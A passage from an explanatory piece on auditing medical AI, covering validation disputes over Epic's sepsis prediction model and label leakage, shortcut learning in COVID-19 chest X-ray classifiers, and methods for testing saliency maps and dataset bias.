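| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sepsis occurred in 7% of patients. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

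Of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, 183 did not get timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. That misreads an ambiguous sentence in the study. The 183 are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, so the model must have caught a higher share of those whom clinicians missed. Even so, the model flagged 38 patients in total for each of the 183.

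### How both figures can be honest

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said that Epic had not made a mistake in its analysis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that he considered Epic's definition unusual but asked people not to mock the company.

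Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Billing habits differ between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is unlikely to have it on the bill. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, counting patients who met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or who had a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

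Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. According to Singh, the model had learned to predict the cases that clinicians caught, at the moment they caught them. A model can do well at that task and still be no help with the patients clinicians overlook.

Finally, a patient who stays for several days collects hundreds of scores, and the analyst must decide which ones count. Three later studies each computed two or more figures from the same set of scores, and the results show how much such choices matter.

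- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Besides the CDC's, these were the criteria that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and Sepsis-3, which is common in research.
- Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. They varied how soon sepsis had to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct.
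- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, first took one top score per hospitalisation, as most studies do. They then went through 31,951 hospitalisations hour by hour, asking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

| Study | Model version | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Medicare criteria | AUROC 0.94 |
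| | | Sepsis-3 | AUROC 0.89 |
| | | CDC surveillance definition | AUROC 0.85 |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 1 | Sepsis at any time in the visit | Positive predictive value 31.4% |
| | | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Positive predictive value 7.6% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | One top score per hospitalisation | AUROC 0.86 |
| | | Hour by hour | AUROC 0.62 |

Tuttle and colleagues explain why taking one score per hospitalisation made the model look better. For patients who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, so it didn't count false alarms on earlier days. Most of the other patients went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Doctors see every alert as it comes, so the hour-by-hour figures are closer to their experience. The researchers found 24 false alerts for each true one when they counted by hour,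 compared with six when they counted by hospitalisation.

A vendor could report only the most favorable row of such a table without stating anything false. An AUROC for sepsis means little unless the vendor also says who counted as having sepsis, when it began and which scores went into the calculation.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also catch fewer than the 843 cases, and the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC. The hospital had also adopted the same threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, as later results from other hospitals show.

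The company also denied that the model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes its statement that customers can see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. That is far more than Northpointe disclosed about COMPAS. But the researchers objected to "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", and a website open only to customers does not resolve that objection.

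Epic's last argument was that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified the 183 whom doctors might otherwise have missed. This is a fair way to judge an early warning, but the argument depends on when the alerts came. An alert is valuable if doctors would otherwise treat the patient late, but much less so if they have already begun to investigate.

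### Cutting off the scores at the doctor's first order

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, and those orders go into the records the model uses. The score can then rise because of the doctor's suspicion, even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. Researchers call this label leakage, because an input reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

| Time | Event | Score |
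|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She arrives with a cough and a slight fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | Her pulse is a little faster | 4 |
| 11:30 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 4 |
| 11:45 | The orders enter the calculation, and an alert appears | 9 |
| 13:00 | A test shows kidney damage, and she now meets the criteria for sepsis | 9 |
| 15:00 | She is in intensive care | 32 |

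If an analyst counts every score, this patient's highest is 32. If the analyst stops counting when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, her highest is 9, and the model is credited with an alert 75 minutes before sepsis. But the doctor had placed his order 15 minutes before that alert, so it gave him no new information. If the analyst stops counting at the order, the patient's highest score is 4, and the model is counted as having missed her. Suppose another patient, who never develops sepsis, has a highest score of 6. The model ranks the two patients correctly under the first two methods but wrongly under the third, which lowers its AUROC.

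Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this comparison on 77,582 hospitalisations at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%. The method needs only stored scores and records with reliable times:

1. For each patient with sepsis, find the time at which she first met the clinical criteria.
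2. Find the first order for any of four things that suggest a doctor suspects sepsis: a blood culture, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), antibiotics or intravenous fluids.
3. Choose a cut-off, discard all later scores, and give each hospitalisation the highest score that remains, since one high score is enough to set off an alert.
4. Calculate the performance measures, then repeat with a different cut-off.

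In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The usual evaluations include scores up to the time the patient meets the criteria, so many of those scores come from after a doctor had begun to act.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
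| Before that and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Its positive predictive value of 5% is also about the same as the base rate, so a patient with an alert before doctors acted was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient on the wards.

### What the drop proves

The result refutes the claim that version 1 gave doctors early warning at this hospital in those years. A score that ranks patients no better than chance until a doctor places an order doesn't give that doctor advance notice.

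The model's worse performance before the first order is weaker evidence that it was copying doctors, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information of every kind. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in two ways. They sorted the sepsis cases into five groups by number of orders, and the model did worse before the first order in all five, though the gap narrowed as the number grew. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell with the earlier cut-off, from 0.60 to 0.51.

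A model that could not have used the doctors' orders thus lost 0.09, while Epic's lost 0.15. The subtraction is crude, but it suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from the orders.

Long hospital stays may also have lowered the figures. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. Patients who stay for days have many more chances to reach a high score by chance. This may help explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5, but the same problem affected the simple model.

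The choice of orders may also have set the cut-off too early, which would be unfair to the model. Lactate was the first of the four orders in nearly half of the sepsis cases, and 38% of lactate orders came from a standard bundle, so some may have been routine. But when the researchers used only antibiotics and fluids as the signal, the AUROC was still just 0.55.

A hospital could test for copying more directly by calculating the score twice for the same patient, with and without an antibiotic order. Epic says that administrators can see the formula, so they could instead look up the weight on that input. A large weight would confirm the leak, but measuring how much it affects early warning would still require timed records like those in Michigan.

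In the Houston emergency departments, which also used version 1 of the model, half of the alerts on patients with sepsis appeared after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues report a median lead time of zero minutes.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. They also repeated the comparison with doctors' first orders, this time for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures.

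| Health system | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before the first order | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

These results support Epic, which had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The results at all four systems were close to that range or better. The AUROC barely fell when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order. When the model caught a case, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the system. Version 2 also beat version 1 on every measure at every site.

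The results are less impressive given the last column. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. In Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases.

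The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. Kamran's team studied people admitted to hospital, whereas the new validation included everyone seen in the emergency department. Many of them have minor complaints, so the model can easily rank them below someone with a serious infection. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. It would therefore be wrong to say that version 2 raised Michigan's figure from 0.47 to 0.80.

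Sepsis-3 also depends on the doctor's judgement. As the researchers applied it, a patient has sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would count as not having it, and any alert for her would count as a false alarm. Conversely, the alerts were live at all four systems and may have prompted some of the orders that made them look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to version 2, which makes the second problem less likely to have had a large effect.

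Two other studies avoided live alerts by running version 2 with its scores hidden from staff. Tuttle's team did not retrain the model locally, which makes theirs the stricter external validation. In their study, the model's AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalisation, matching the top of Epic's range, but it was much lower when calculated hour by hour for the same patients.

With Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although they write that limiting the scores to those before clinical recognition caused no significant loss under any of their three definitions. Precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients in the comparison had probably changed, and the drop in AUROC may not indicate leakage.

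According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Different hospitals and other Epic tools

Version 1's performance also varied widely between hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.72 in a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. With version 2, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

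*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. It pooled the results when several studies had tested the same tool.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
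| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Epic's figure was higher every time, but the gap varied widely. Epic's figures for deterioration and for death in intensive care were close to the recomputed ones. Patel and colleagues say that the tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care fell below Epic's reported ranges. For readmission the difference is small, and the two ranges as printed touch at 0.73. The gap for missed appointments is larger than the one for end-of-life care, but Epic had published no range to compare it with.

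Some of the shortfall comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only people with cancer, who are more alike than the general population and so harder to rank. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89 but still well below it.

The pooled sepsis figure rests on less evidence than its 922,754 patients suggest. Nine of its 11 results come from the single hospital network. The other two are the Michigan studies, whose dates overlap, so the review probably counts some patients twice. The reviewers also had to choose among Kamran's three AUROCs and used 0.62. The review does not include a 2023 validation by Cull and colleagues. Dutta's team reports that this study defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's original range, as one would expect from a definition similar to Epic's own.

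An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, that the review mostly covers first-generation models and that the current sepsis model allows the local adjustment the reviewers recommend. This is a reasonable reply about version 2, but it doesn't help the organisations that still use version 1.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a vendor's tool in two emergency departments, accounting for the threshold in use and when alerts appeared. This tool also performed worse than its vendor had reported, which the researchers attribute to differences in patients, staff routines and record-keeping. Only 0.34% of visits after the launch involved sepsis, which makes a high positive predictive value very hard to achieve.

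### Whether patients did better

A tool with a disappointing AUROC can still help patients if staff respond well to its alerts. After the launch of the paediatric tool, the average time to a first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be chance. Because the study compared two periods, other changes at the hospitals may also have contributed.

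The best evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised trial of version 1 in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland. All patients received standard care, but staff saw the model's warnings for only some of them. Barey told Siwicki that the patients whose staff saw the warnings got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and that the hospital ended the trial early to use the warnings for everyone. MetroHealth reports that the patients in the warning group also had more days "alive and out of hospital".

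That measure rises if patients survive longer or go home sooner. Barey said patients did both, but ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* mentions only the shorter stays. Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to overstate the benefit. Still, random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

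Other results are mixed. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports an analysis of past emergency patients in which the model made no difference to how soon they got antibiotics. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. They call it the only study to suggest better outcomes from Epic's model, but they overlook the MetroHealth trial.

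The MetroHealth and Michigan results can both be right. An alert that appears after a doctor has ordered a blood culture gives no early warning, but it may remind a busy team to start antibiotics without waiting for the result. At MetroHealth, the alert also went to pharmacists, who could prepare the drugs. The trial is evidence that the alert and the response to it helped patients there, but it doesn't show whether the model detected sepsis before the doctors did. None of these studies measured whether version 2, which seems to give earlier warning, saves more lives.

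## Chest X-ray classifiers: finding what an image model looks at

A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike each of the 50 named inputs to Epic's first sepsis model. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has 50,176 inputs, so an auditor has to find out which parts of the picture affect the result. The best-documented attempt examined COVID-19 classifiers from 2020. They had near-perfect test scores, but the stated explanation of how they worked was largely false.

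Chest X-rays looked like a good way to sort patients arriving at hospital because they are cheap, fast and portable. But according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, only radiologists with more than ten years' experience could read them for COVID-19 with high specificity. Several groups trained neural networks to do it instead. The networks were said to work by detecting signs of disease in the lungs.

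DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested that claim in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, said they had examined "multiple models recently put forward". For the preprint, they trained their own networks using published recipes, so its results apply to those recipes and not to any particular product.

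### How the training data created a shortcut

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so developers used whatever they could find. DeGrave and colleagues copied the usual approach in their first dataset and tried to improve on it in their second.

| | Patients without COVID-19 | Patients with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital | 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites |
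| Second dataset | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the same region |

In the first dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Anything that differed consistently between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, or an arrow a journal author had drawn on the image. This is called a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the test data but isn't what the tool is said to detect.

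As in the pneumonia project, the cases set aside for testing had the same problem, so testing on them could not reveal it. The test was also small, because the researchers reserved a tenth of the positive images, or about 40, for each run.

They expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because both halves came from one region and the same research team had published them. But the halves covered different periods, and the positive images came from a wider range of hospitals.

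### Testing on the other source

The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The chart in DeGrave and colleagues' preprint shows an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The drop was no smaller for the networks trained on the Spanish data.

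A fall like this could have other causes. Large networks may be especially prone to learning irrelevant details, so the researchers tried two simpler models, but the gap remained. Scientists may also choose X-rays with obvious disease for their papers, while many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap still remained.

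External testing can also miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both settings. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that recognised male chests would do better than chance in both without detecting the disease. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

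### Mapping the important pixels

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, colours each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients:

attribution of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i)

Here x is the patient's image and x′ is a baseline image for comparison. The calculation works like this:

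1. Pick a baseline. The researchers used COVID-negative images from the training data.
2. Choose a random point in a gradual blend from the baseline to the patient's image.
3. At that point, measure the slope, meaning how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Multiply the slope by the difference in brightness between the patient's pixel and the baseline's.
5. Repeat with many baselines and blends, and take the average.

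Suppose a model has only two inputs, the brightness of a letter in the corner and the cloudiness of the lungs, and its score is 5 × letter + 2.5 × lungs. The baseline image has values of 0 and 0.2, and the patient's image has 1 and 0.6. Multiplying each input's weight by its change from the baseline gives attributions of 5 × 1 = 5 for the letter and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 for the lungs. They add up to 6, the difference between the two images' scores. On the map, the letter would appear five times as strong as the lungs.

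The maps of the COVID-19 networks sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the side markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the bottom corners were highlighted most strongly. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

### Generating pairs of images

Next, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. It learned to change COVID-negative X-rays to resemble the positive ones, and vice versa. To keep each converted image similar to its original, the training also required that converting it back reproduce the original. An auditor can then compare the two versions to see what changed.

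The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the researchers gave the altered images to their classifiers, the predictions reliably flipped.

The pairs show what distinguishes the two groups of images, which may include things the classifier ignores. The flipped predictions show that the classifier responded to something in the altered images, but the generator had changed the lungs and the markers together. To separate the two, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The paper reports the outputs as log odds, which convert to these probabilities:

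| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | About 1 in a million | About 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved up | About 1 in 76,000 | About 1 in 120 |

Any crude edit might disturb a network, so the researchers repeated each swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did. By the reported p-values, only four in 1,000 had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and the same was true of the shoulders.

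This is the strongest evidence in the study that a marker can affect the diagnosis. However, the table covers individual images, and the positive image remained firmly positive without its original marker. Other features of that image must have contributed to the prediction, and they could have been signs of disease or more shortcuts.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and shortcuts were a major reason.

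### Randomising the model's weights

An attribution map is a claim about how a model works, and it can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it identifies the factors that produced the output, but an unfaithful one can still look right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test, which is to replace a network's weights with random numbers. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change.

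The researchers made a map for a trained network, then randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the output, and compared the new maps with the original. They also randomised single layers.

| Method | What it calculates | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope for each pixel | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Slopes for broad regions, taken from a late layer | The map changed |
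| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values set to zero along the way | The map hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients | Slope times difference from one baseline | The map still looked similar, but positive and negative values were scrambled |

Guided backpropagation produced much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A map that highlights a bird's outline seems convincing because people usually expect a good classifier to use that part of the photograph.

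In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the images' correct labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of the digit.

The result for integrated gradients matters for the COVID-19 study, which used an extension of that method called expected gradients. Both methods multiply the slope by the difference in brightness between the image and a baseline. A white letter on a black background differs greatly from most baselines, so it could stand out on the map even if the slopes were random. DeGrave and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee that these methods give no importance to unimportant pixels. But the guarantee does little to prevent misleading maps, because a large image network usually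 responds at least slightly to every pixel. The highlighted markers would therefore have been weak evidence without the marker swaps.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. A good map should highlight the object the model needs. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper accepts the original principle that a map must depend on the model, but its result weakens the case for rejecting a method after one failed test.

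### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Randomising the weights can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but a map that does change may still be wrong, and researchers can't check it because they don't know what the correct map looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building models with a known fault. For a model that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that the model would learn to use the tag.

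To confirm that it had, they took images that the model did not classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They accepted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted signal. They then measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

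| Method | Match when the model relied on the tag | Match when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it and, only somewhat less strongly, when it didn't. An auditor with just one model to examine would find it hard to tell whether that model used the tag. When the planted signal was a blurred background, every method performed poorly.

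The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the groups with explanations gave the faulty models a median of 3, and the group without explanations gave them 4. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only in the group given TCAV explanations. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so an auditor would already have to suspect the hospital tag to test for it.

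A map can be convincing but unfaithful. It may trace the picture instead of the model's reasoning, and people tend to accept it when it matches their expectations. Even a faithful map shows where a model is sensitive but not what it detects there. If the map highlights the lungs, the model could be responding to disease or to how sharp the image is. Explanations written by language models can also be plausible but unfaithful. The party under audit can also make its explanations look innocent, so auditors need to generate their own.

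### Removing the features the map calls important

Another check deletes the supposedly important pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. The difficulty is that a picture full of grey holes looks like nothing the network has seen before, so accuracy may fall because of the holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training again:

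1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, according to the method being checked.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with removing pixels at random. A good ranking should do more damage.

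On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the network was right 76.68% of the time. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Hooker and colleagues found that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation ranked pixels no better than chance, and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

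The test also works on tables of data. The researchers first tried it on an artificial table with 16 columns, only four of which contained information about the answer, and deliberately ranked the columns in the worst possible order. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed the 12 useless columns, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good.

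In that example, all 16 columns shared the same random noise, so the original model depended on the 12 "useless" columns to cancel the noise in the other four, although a retrained model could manage without them. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures which features contain information that a new model would need. These can differ from the features the existing tool uses, which are usually what an auditor wants to know.

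Duplicated information also causes problems. If a hospital's name appears in two corners of an X-ray, removing one copy may not lower accuracy at all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test consistently gives blurry maps better scores, so a method can score well without being more faithful.

### Looking for shortcuts in the data

Shortcuts begin in the training data, so an auditor with access to those data can search for them before anyone trains a model. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, is designed for this kind of search. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, and The Jerusalem Post reported on it in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's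 age or the year of the photograph.

The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. If Y is the diagnosis, A is the attribute and H is uncertainty in bits, then

utility = H(Y) − H(Y given A).

A dataset might contain 1,000 skin photographs from a cancer clinic, half of them showing cancer, and 1,000 from a general clinic, 10% of them showing cancer. If we don't know which clinic a photograph came from, our uncertainty about its diagnosis is 0.88 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.73 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.15 bits. The paper's scores also adjust for chance and the number of categories.

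The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image. If nothing in the photographs revealed the clinic, a classifier could not exploit it. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. These are some of the results for 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task was to separate malignant from benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
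|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three are unrelated to skin, but they can reveal the camera or the clinic. Although the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, a model could still largely recover the original dimensions.

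To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that any model could detect, trained models on the marked images, and then reversed the mark's relationship to the diagnosis in the test images. When the mark's utility matched that of the top three attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real change of camera would rarely reverse the pattern completely.

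They also tested 5,201 excerpts from medical records for the task of recognising stigmatising language. The medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Among 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. Such gaps can reveal how staff treated a patient, as test orders did in the kidney-injury models.

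G-AUDIT shows only that a shortcut is available, so an auditor still has to test whether the finished model uses it. Someone with medical knowledge must also decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a fault, because some attributes are legitimate evidence of disease. The tool can examine only attributes that someone has recorded. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) illustrates the tool with a clinic that often placed rulers beside skin lesions, but the skin-image audit did not include rulers as an attribute. To include them, someone would first have had to label the photographs that contained one.

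*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, used planted marks and hundreds of trained models to show that it could find nearly invisible marks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead used classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. These found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. The result covers only sharpness and contrast, so a model trained on those three collections could still use a side marker to predict the label.

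*RoentMod* (2025) also edits images, combining two existing image generators to alter chosen findings in a real chest X-ray. It tests whether a model trained to recognise many diseases uses one as a sign of another, a shortcut that the COVID-19 study did not examine closely. If adding one disease to an image raises the score for a different one, the model may be relying on how often the two occur together. The results suggest that leading models do this. However, the method depends on the editor changing only the chosen findings, and a generator trained on hospital images may have learned the same associations between diseases.

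Some shortcuts are visible to anyone who knows to look for them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings and chest drains among known examples. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that recognises the drain is detecting a diagnosis that someone has already made, as Epic's first sepsis model partly did. The same paper warns that networks can also use signals that people can't see, which an auditor who relies on inspecting images by eye would miss.

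Removing a shortcut can also be harder than finding it. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models that appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. The models were picking up differences between X-ray machines and clinics. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove these cues had only marginal success because the models learned other hidden patterns instead. A vendor that says it has fixed a shortcut therefore needs to have the corrected model retested, including for shortcuts the first audit did not find.

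## Interview scoring and welfare fraud scoring: changing one input at a time

The strongest evidence against the COVID-19 classifiers came from swapping one marker between two X-rays and leaving the rest of each picture alone. An auditor can do the same with a job applicant or a welfare claimant if the tool accepts cases from her, and she needs neither the source code nor the training data. This method, controlled input change, has four steps:

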